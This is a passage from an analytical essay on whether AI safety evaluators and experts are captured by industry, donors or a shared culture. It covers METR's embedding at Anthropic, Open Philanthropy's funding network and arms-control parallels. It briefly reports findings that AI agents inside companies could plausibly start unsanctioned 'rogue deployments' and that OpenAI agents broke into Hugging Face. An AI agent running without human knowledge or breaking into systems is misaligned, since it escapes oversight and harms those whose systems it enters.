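Kwak's theory predicts the most trouble when evaluators work on site. They see the same people every day, rely on them to explain how things work, and want to stay on good terms with them. The comparison with bank examiners isn't very reassuring either, since one of Kwak's examples is an examiner who told a bank executive that he was "one of you". Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas Gyges points out that Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

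Shorter visits would give evaluators less time to befriend company staff, but also less time to learn about the company. Several evaluators who are independent of each other may be a better safeguard. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let in multiple organisations and to encourage them to say where they disagree with each other and with company staff. This works less well if the organisations share advisers and board members, because they may then make the same mistakes.

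### Critical findings

METR has criticised the companies that hosted it. The *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but not to make them hard to shut down. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models had been low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

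METR also objected to Anthropic's wording. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

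These are real criticisms, and METR published them shortly before Anthropic first sold its shares to the public. But investors may be pleased to hear that the company's research is going twice as fast. METR's own estimate was also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check the redacted evidence for themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement, so it matters more whether METR's staff are too friendly with the company.

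METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, between August and October, and Anthropic announced the new access only in mid-October. The criticism therefore mostly shows what METR was willing to say before its six employees settled in. Noticeably gentler reports on similar problems in the future would support the charge, while equally critical ones would count against it.

### Dissent in the field

AI safety experts disagree sharply about how to treat AI companies, and some criticise them in ways people don't usually criticise valued colleagues. Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon both gave up large sums so they could leave their employers and criticise them, and Bengio has urged people who care about safety to quit the leading companies.

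The embedded evaluators have also divided the field. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, although he likes the four evaluators and is glad that OpenAI let them in voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no, so it is evidently willing to go against OpenAI's wishes.

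People can have the same friends and read the same forums and still disagree about whether to trust Anthropic. Dissent among safety experts is strong evidence that the field as a whole hasn't adopted the companies' outlook. It is weaker evidence about the evaluators who work on site, because an expert who thinks nobody should cooperate with these companies is unlikely to have applied for the job.

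## The charge that a movement and its donors control AI safety expertise

In the autumn of 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young were helping the US Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, prepare AI laws. Each had a fellow in his office paid by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that received money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described the fellows as part of a network that Open Philanthropy had built across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

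Such reports led to a charge of epistemic capture. Critics say that Open Philanthropy's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and the effective altruists around them had already decided that AI might destroy humanity. According to these critics, they then paid for researchers, analysts and congressional staff who agreed, and governments mistook these people's advice for independent advice.

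### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of Horizon fellows. By the time of Politico's report, more than a dozen fellows were working on AI in Washington. Besides the Senate offices, they worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, at two congressional committees important to AI legislation, and at think tanks such as RAND. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay people to work in government this way, and other groups also do it.

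Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from.

The sponsors denied directing anyone. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity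 and didn't expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

This is some evidence of selection, though someone can be interested in a risk and still think it is small. The denials also don't address part of the charge, because a funder that picks people who already agree with it doesn't need to tell them what to do.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the story from the right. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It focused especially on export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Two fellows' profiles on Horizon's site mentioned work on such controls. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

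Banks's office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Even if the fellow had, many Republicans want to keep chips from China for military reasons and don't need an effective altruist to persuade them. Horizon said that the host offices decide what fellows work on. A source close to the institute added that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments. A better test would compare bills from offices that hosted fellows with bills from similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one.

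One episode at RAND shows how hard it is to tell selection from ordinary patronage. In April 2023 RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy to study risks from advanced AI. That month Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and well-known effective altruist, emailed several people a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

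The secrecy looks bad, but the grant probably didn't change Alstott's mind, since he already belonged to the movement. It may have given someone with his views more time and standing, which is all that epistemic capture requires. To decide whether this was capture, we would need to know whether Open Philanthropy would also have paid a RAND researcher who opposed licensing.

### Attention to the wrong harms

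The critics in Politico's report mostly wanted stricter rules for AI that companies were already selling. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

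RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and other problems at the same time. Analysts can, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, which he thought would pass one law on AI and then lose interest. If he is right, the time senators spend on extinction leaves less for other problems. His complaint is much weaker if Congress keeps returning to AI. Lawmakers were still introducing AI bills three years later, which is some evidence against him.

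Raji also thought licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies had ties to Open Philanthropy. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy.

Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare startups. The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's chief executive had asked Congress for it, while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". So experts funded by Open Philanthropy were asking for licensing even though a company its donors had invested in opposed it.

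### How much money, and what share

*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI by October 2023. Some grants were very large for such a small field.

| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
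| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
| RAND | $15.5 million, of which $10 million was for biosecurity | April and May 2023 |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress | $34.6 million in five grants | March 2025 to October 2026 |

The last row is the sum of entries in Epoch AI's *Funders*, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Most of the total came from a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports another large grant, to Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the startup Hugging Face.

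CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. It was also the biggest recipient in one year's accounts of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which summarises tax filings, shows 262 grants worth $312 million. Of that, CSET, Horizon and RAND together received $40 million, or about 13 percent. Most of the couple's money therefore went to other recipients, but that doesn't make the grants less important to the think tanks.

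Estimates of Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety funding are rough. *Longtermist Funders*, a page on the unofficial reference site EA Crux Project, puts it at about 60 percent of external funding. External funding presumably excludes what companies spend on their own safety research, so Coefficient Giving's share of all spending on AI safety would be smaller. A researcher it turned down could still apply elsewhere, but might have to compete for the remaining 40 percent of external funding with everyone else it had turned down.

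Some of the new think tanks in Matsakis's report had funders other than Moskovitz. Americans for Responsible Innovation began with its co-founder's own money, and the AI Policy Institute with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance. Both founders, however, had been active in effective altruist student groups. A critic who counted only Moskovitz's grants would miss these two think tanks. Blaming the movement instead would cover them, but the critic would then have to explain who controlled the movement.

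Coefficient Giving has also gained other donors. In a conversation published by Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna said that Coefficient Giving had directed more than $200 million from them in 2025. This reduces its dependence on one couple, but if the same staff choose the grants, the field still relies on their judgement about who deserves money.

Many future donors may have made their fortunes from AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives. The grantmaker's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The same donor could then both hold a fixed belief about AI and profit from AI, which would make the charges of epistemic and industry capture harder to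 separate.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, his warning about extinction received more than 173 million views on X. The heads of several AI companies then called for a slower pace. The Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism.

Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who had earlier accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, called the groups linked to the movement a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules could handicap the United States against other countries. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's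 AI villain*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military.

A memo by one of Trump's political advisers circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, quote its claim that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser also wrote that the movement put "shrimp over families", and called the family and professional links between its funders and Anthropic "The Anthropic knot".

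Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term. But Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* points out that another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote a post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist".

Much of this campaign was about what effective altruists believe on other subjects. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) complained that the head of the evaluator METR had supported open borders. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. These views are evidence about who works in the field, but not about whether METR measures models accurately, which an opponent of immigration could check by running the same test.

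Other accusations relied on association. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the *Stanford Review*, alleged that a planned campaign was behind an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight and Encode, had helped to organise the letter. Wang's evidence against Guidelight's head, Page Hedley, included an account on the Effective Altruism Forum and a 2016 talk at one of the movement's conferences. This evidence shows that Hedley knew the movement well, but not that anyone else planned the letter or that the signatories, who worked at competing companies, were insincere.

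Raji and Sacks described much the same network of donors, think tanks and fellows. Raji thought it had made Congress worry about the wrong harms and might lead to laws that suited the biggest companies. Sacks thought it had exaggerated the danger and would lead to laws that held American companies back. Both could be partly right, since a field can neglect bias and exaggerate the risk of extinction at the same time. But they would judge the network against different baselines, because if Moskovitz's money vanished, Raji would hope for more rules on the AI now in use and Sacks would hope for fewer rules.

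Evidence for one complaint therefore often does not support the other. A list of grants supports both, because it shows only that the donors had influence. To establish the deviation that Raji alleges, a critic would have to find neglected work on present harms that lawmakers would otherwise have used, while the deviation that Sacks alleges would require evidence that the experts' estimates of danger are too high.

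### Does METR need Anthropic to succeed?

The accusation that spread most widely against a single group of experts concerned METR, whose staff now work inside Anthropic. On 14 September Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), announced an "audit" of Anthropic's finances and called for a congressional investigation. The argument had four links:

1. Moskovitz put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures. They rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and now make up most of its portfolio.
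2. Good Ventures is the main funder of the organisations around METR, including those that fund METR itself.
3. If Anthropic failed, many of those organisations would fail too, so METR can't afford to harm it.
4. METR is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll".

Public tax records can't confirm the first link. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the foundation's filings up to June 2024, before the alleged transfer, and doesn't itemise its investments. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, reports that Moskovitz moved $500 million of Anthropic shares into "a nonprofit vehicle" in November 2025, but doesn't identify the vehicle as Good Ventures.

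The size of the holding depends heavily on when it was valued at $500 million. Longterm Wiki gives Anthropic's value as $350 billion in January 2026, and by September Gyges called it a trillion-dollar business. Shares worth $500 million in late 2025 would have roughly tripled by then, to about $1.4 billion. They could have reached $7.7 billion only if the $500 million valuation dated from much earlier, when the company was worth far less.

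Good Ventures had assets of $7.9 billion in June 2024. If the rest of its portfolio stayed level, Anthropic shares worth $7.7 billion would now be just under half of the total, and shares worth $1.4 billion would be about 15 percent. So "most of its portfolio" is probably an exaggeration, though even the lower figure would give the foundation a large financial interest in Anthropic. Because Moskovitz has promised to give away his returns, his philanthropy gains when Anthropic's value rises, wherever he keeps the shares.

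The second link is the weakest. METR's funding statement lists more than a dozen sources, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute. It doesn't list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. But it also mentions "many others" and pooled funds, which combine money from several donors, so it doesn't rule out a smaller or indirect contribution from either.

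According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, METR received $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7 percent of it from contributions. The public version of its tax return doesn't name the donors.

Gyges makes a more careful case than Bass. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and several prominent METR employees used to work for the grantmaker. Gyges also says that METR received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. METR's statement doesn't mention RAND, and Gyges admits having no proof that the grantmaker meant the money for METR. But if the grant was that large, it was nearly three-quarters of METR's 2024 income, and readers would want to know about it.

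A different investor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is easier to connect to METR. He led Anthropic's first big funding round, and he gives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR does name. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* puts his 2025 grant at up to $548,000, including a pledge to match other donations. He therefore does seem to help fund METR, but that amount is about 4 percent of its 2024 income, and METR could easily survive without him.

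The third link holds only if METR's funders depend on Anthropic. Good Ventures spent $377 million on charity in the year to June 2024. Even without any Anthropic shares or any return on its other investments, its assets at that date would have covered 21 years of spending at that rate. Pew, Packard and the British government would certainly survive Anthropic's failure.

The last link is false as Bass states it. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and its tax return shows no income from selling services in 2024. The evaluator Anthropic does pay is the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

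METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant". Gyges argues that this access is worth millions of dollars and amounts to payment. It is certainly a benefit, though an evaluator that had to pay a company to test its models would also be in an odd position. However, METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering. Anthropic says that an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally, and METR could more easily meet that standard if it paid for any access it doesn't need for evaluations.

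METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote in *quick takes* that METR would accept money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations from employees of the leading AI companies.

Coefficient Giving's own rules would also not cover the conflict of interest that Bass alleges, because the published summary of its *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers staff, and the alleged conflict involves donors. The policy requires staff to disclose close friends, partners and financial interests, and allows them to be removed from a decision. Coefficient Giving could answer much of the suspicion by publishing which AI shares its main donors hold, and METR could do so by listing amounts and dates, as Epoch AI does.

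### Three charges in one post

Bass called all of this "regulatory capture", but the post makes three separate charges.

| Claim | Charge | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| METR's funders gain when Anthropic's shares rise, so METR will go easy on the company | Industry capture | One Anthropic investor seems to pay a small part of METR's budget, and METR gets free use of models. No public record shows that Good Ventures pays a large part |
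| Staff at METR, its funders and Anthropic are one community and "just shuffle between organizations" | Cultural capture | METR admits to strong social ties with company staff. Whether these have changed its findings is unknown |
| The same donors pay for the warnings, the journalism and the evaluators, in an "ideological monoculture" | Epistemic capture | Coefficient Giving pays for many of the field's organisations and at least one news outlet. Whether it rejects people for their conclusions is unknown |

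The charges of industry capture and epistemic capture lead us to expect opposite mistakes. An evaluator that wanted Anthropic's shares to rise would play down the danger of the company's models, while one that served a movement of "doomers" would exaggerate it. Bass avoids this conflict by saying that frightening claims are good publicity for Anthropic. But on that reasoning, no report METR wrote could count in its favour, because a reassuring one would show that it was protecting the company and an alarming one would show that it was advertising the company.

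The claim about journalism is easier to test. Transformer, a publication about AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. If Bass were right, Transformer would be unlikely to damage Anthropic. Yet its editor, Shakeel Hashim, attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October, a few weeks before the company went public. His attack is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic's profits control the network. It doesn't refute the charge of epistemic capture, because he criticised the bill for being too weak.

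### What the funders and experts reply

The funders' most practical reply is that somebody has to pay. Berger told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves. Zwetsloot said government offices should have their own permanent technical staff, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He also said he hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary.

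This argument was strong when the field had hardly any other donors, but it is weaker now, as METR shows. If Pew, Packard and the British government will pay for work on the risk of losing control of AI, an organisation in this field can find money outside the movement. That is good for METR's independence, but other organisations now have less excuse for relying on one grantmaker.

Levine also said that Open Philanthropy funded many people who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". CSET told Politico that some of its researchers emphasised present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, and a responsible AI lab at Cornell. These examples show that the donors don't demand agreement on everything. But a researcher who studies bias may have no opinion about extinction, so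 a grant to her is little evidence of how the donors treat people who reject the movement's central belief.

Another reply is that many researchers are worried without any help from the movement, including many in the survey of mostly academic AI researchers that Scott Alexander cites. This is the most persuasive reply, because the survey's organisers didn't select people for being worried. Moskovitz's money is therefore very unlikely to have created the concern.

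Donors could still have influenced how much attention the concern gets and which remedies experts recommend. Alstott, for example, drafted his licensing plan while working at a think tank that had received Open Philanthropy money.

The public is worried too. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The poll is poor evidence about the risk, since most people have only heard about it second-hand, and critics would say that the donors paid for some of what they heard. It does suggest that politicians who respond to the concern are listening to voters as well as to fellows.

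### Who paid for the backlash

The movement's accusers also have donors. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 posts on X from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising METR. All nine predated the resignation, and the number of posts making each one rose sharply right after it.

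Many of the most active accounts had links to the industry or the White House. Some belonged to people from Leading the Future, the political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped found, and from Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks that doesn't disclose its donors. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a well-funded campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

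Johnston's evidence shows who was vocal, but not that anyone coordinated them. A resignation that millions of people saw would have drawn criticism anyway. He searched for accounts that pushed this particular message, so he can't say what share of all criticism came from the industry. He also found busy accounts with no known industry ties, including some on the left. He accepts that the safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too. He publishes in Model Republic, an outlet of the Midas Project, a watchdog that often criticises AI companies.

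Model Republic's later investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found signs of payment by tracing links in posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays people for clicks. At least two dozen campaigns concerned AI, and some promoted attacks on "AI doomers". Only three of the promoted articles favoured caution. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz and to OpenAI's president. Most of the other posts disclosed nothing, and Urban Legend declined to comment, so the clients behind them remain uncertain.

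Several of the campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. Schachtel is also a source of the complaint that effective altruism's donors are "all Bay Area progressives", which NBC News quotes in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. His employer's interests don't make him wrong about the donors' politics, but they are a reason to treat what he says with the same caution as a METR employee's praise of Coefficient Giving.

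The AI industry's opponents outspent its supporters in the 2026 midterms. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that AI-focused political funds on what she calls the Tech Right had spent $27.9 million by 6 November. Funds that wanted more safety rules or campaigned against the industry on populist grounds had spent $44.4 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-industry fund, and OpenAI's president and his wife had given another $25 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the fund started with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter.

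The figures don't separate cleanly into industry money and movement money. Wang reports that Public First, which finances one of the safety-side funds, gets most of its money from Anthropic. AI companies and people who run or invest in them were therefore funding both sides of the dispute over whether funders had captured the experts.

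## How the three charges fit arms control experts

In the late 1950s a group of American strategists and scientists began to argue that the United States and the Soviet Union could make nuclear war less likely by limiting their weapons together, even if neither gave them up. Many of them worked at RAND, Harvard or MIT. Their aim was stability, meaning that neither side should be able to gain by striking first. They concluded that missile defences could make war more likely, because a side that could block retaliation would have less to fear from striking first.

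Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's, and a defence can shoot down 100. The defence would hardly matter against an attack with all 1,000, but it could stop all 100 missiles the victim had left to retaliate with. It is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first. On this reasoning, both countries would be safer without it.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes how arms control experts' ideas ended up in a treaty. Leaders had no experience of nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers, so they relied on the experts' theories and models. The US government adopted the experts' ideas as its basis for negotiation, and American experts presented them to Soviet scientists at meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the case against missile defences in 1967,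 but his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972.

Adler treats the Americans as a loose epistemic community made up of several factions that had common rivals. Some critics accuse arms control experts of being too attached to nuclear weapons, while others accuse them of being too eager for agreements with America's enemies.

### Money from weapons makers and governments

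The charge of industry capture is that experts who take money from weapons makers defend nuclear deterrence and the spending on it more than they otherwise would. If the charge is true, these experts will be lukewarm about disarmament.

Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, examined who funds foreign policy and defence think tanks. They took the top 40 think tanks in each field from a 2017 ranking, counted those on both lists once, and excluded seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption. Of the remaining 45, 58 percent listed donations from companies that make or maintain nuclear weapon systems, 91 percent listed donations from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, and 56 percent listed both.

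Egeland and Pelopidas conclude that all 45 think tanks took money from one source or the other. Their percentages imply 42, but nine of the think tanks are part of such governments or formally linked to them, which may account for the other three. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which ranked first for defence, disclosed between $1.6 million and $3.6 million from eleven of the companies in one year. Lockheed Martin gave to 14 of the 45.

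The 91 percent figure is less damning than it sounds, because the list covers 39 governments, including every member of NATO as well as Japan, Australia and South Korea. Norway therefore counts as having an interest in keeping nuclear weapons, although in 2013 it hosted a conference on their humanitarian effects that helped start the campaign to ban them. The 58 percent who took company money are better evidence for a charge of industry capture. The study also left out donors who favour disarmament, on the assumption that they give far less.

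Egeland and Pelopidas then interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for donors. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. When asked about avoiding topics that donors or managers wouldn't like, one answered "all the time". Another had resigned after a director cancelled a research project, apparently under pressure from its main funder. A third described a think tank that went bankrupt when its biggest donor, a government under American nuclear protection, withdrew its grants. The analyst was sure that the donor did so because the think tank had criticized deterrence.

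The grant managers' answers are more unusual, because critics who allege capture rarely have evidence of intent. The manager at a weapons company said the company hoped that people who took its money would think twice before contradicting its interests. A former foreign ministry official said the ministry's main deterrent was that it could refuse future funding to people who were "very disloyal". The official also said the ministry had supported cautious arms control thinkers to avoid discussion of a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

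Even so, Egeland and Pelopidas think direct pressure matters less than the kind of selection Holman and Bruner described in cardiology, so the analysts may believe everything they write.

None of this shows how far the money has changed experts' conclusions. The interviewees weren't a representative sample, and Egeland and Pelopidas claim only to have made the charge plausible. Critics who did their own count of industry donations also conceded in *Responsible Statecraft* (2021) that nobody knows how the millions influenced the think tanks' work. A comparison with experts who refuse such money would help. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* takes none from governments or companies involved in nuclear weapons, and it is much more critical of the weapons. But this difference may not be due to funding, because people who dislike nuclear weapons are more likely both to criticise them and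 to turn down the money.

Inferring capture from experts' conclusions also requires a judgment about what they should have concluded. Many think tanks are indifferent or hostile to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons and to promises never to use them first, which Egeland and Pelopidas see as a sign of narrow thinking. But an analyst who thinks deterrence has prevented a third world war could reject both without being paid to. Egeland and Pelopidas also cite the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank with funding from the missile maker Raytheon. Its analysts supported American withdrawal from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and Raytheon reportedly won more than $500 million in missile contracts after the treaty ended. However, Heritage would probably have opposed the treaty even without Raytheon's funding.

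Adler's history counts against the charge, at least for the founders of arms control, who persuaded two governments to give up most of a weapon system that contractors would have been glad to build. In addition, the think tanks that Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed are general foreign policy institutes, chosen partly to explain why so few of them look for alternatives to deterrence. Some specialist arms control groups also take money from NATO governments, but the study covers them in less detail.

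Critics are still pressing the charge. Pelopidas discussed the findings on a panel in February 2025, recorded in the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* (2025). The institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, also publishes Responsible Statecraft. In *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, Egeland and Pelopidas ask think tanks to be more open about who funds them, which would at least make a proper comparison possible.

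### Learning to talk about nuclear war

In the summer of 1984 Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar, attended a workshop on nuclear weapons and arms control for 48 college teachers, ten of them women. After hearing the lecturers calmly discuss nuclear war for two weeks, she wanted to know how they could think that way. She then spent a year at a university centre on defence technology and arms control, where she went to lectures, talked to analysts and interviewed graduate students at different stages of their training.

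Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, describes a language that kept the victims out of sight. "Countervalue attacks" meant burning cities, "collateral damage" meant dead civilians, and a "clean bomb" was one that killed more by blast and less by radiation. To her surprise, she liked many of the men who talked like this and found them decent and funny. She also enjoyed learning the words, as did nearly everyone, hawk or dove. The more she used them, the less nuclear war frightened her.

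At first she asked her questions in plain English, and the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded, however well informed the questions were. When she switched to phrases like "escalation dominance", they gave her long, detailed answers. But she found that she couldn't express her own concerns in their language. Experts could talk about "strategic stability", a balance between weapons systems, but anyone who mentioned "peace" sounded like an activist. She could discuss nuclear weapons for days without thinking about the people they would burn.

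All three of Kwak's mechanisms are recognisable here. The jargon marked people as members of the group, the lecturers dropped the names of presidents and secretaries of state, and participants had lunch with political figures. Cohn also recorded how she thought before and after she joined, which is evidence that most accusations of cultural capture lack. However, this evidence covers only one person, and the change was incomplete. She became less frightened and found it harder to keep the victims in mind, yet she later wrote one of the best-known attacks on the field.

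Forty years later, Larkin (2025) reports a similar experience in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. She read Cohn as a student in 2016, took the language as a challenge, and became a nuclear scholar. She has since caught herself feeling annoyed with outsiders who recoil from the jargon and drop out of a discussion, which she blames on her own "indoctrination". She also defends her colleagues, arguing that every field has insider language, that some detachment is probably necessary to do the work at all, and that the vast majority of people in the field want to reduce nuclear dangers.

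A captor is harder to identify. According to Cohn, mathematicians, economists and a few political scientists invented most of deterrence theory, and its users judged it by its internal logic. Neither she nor Larkin argues that weapons companies taught the theory to its users. Both describe a profession that trains its own members, as surgery and law do.

### Team B and its estimates

If American experts had talked themselves into a peculiar way of thinking, they might also have wrongly assumed that their opponents shared it. Critics on the right accused them of this in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed that the CIA and other agencies had been underestimating the Soviet missile build-up. It persuaded the CIA's director, George Bush, to let outsiders examine the same secret data and write a rival assessment. Three panels took part, and the one on Soviet objectives,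 led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B.

The National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) contains excerpts from Team B's report. Team B mainly accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to behave as Americans would in their place. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too, while Team B thought the Soviet leaders were preparing to fight and win one. Team B also suspected the analysts of playing down the Soviet build-up because of what it implied for arms control talks, though it didn't accuse them of following orders.

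This resembles cultural capture, but the analysts had supposedly absorbed the outlook of American strategists. That outlook included the idea of stability that Adler credits the arms control community with teaching the Soviet Union. Team B even suggested that the ABM Treaty was helping Soviet leaders ensure that their country would survive a war.

The CIA's record gave Team B some support. Garthoff reviews decades of its forecasts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In 1965 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 500 to 800 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970, assuming it wanted only "a satisfactory deterrent". It had 1,371. Garthoff finds the mistake hard to understand, because the United States also wanted a deterrent and had decided to build more than 1,000. So the analysts had attributed American doctrine to the Soviet leaders but overlooked how the United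 States had acted on that doctrine. They would have made a better forecast if they had expected the Soviet Union to build on a similar scale.

Team B's own estimates turned out worse.

| Team B's view in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
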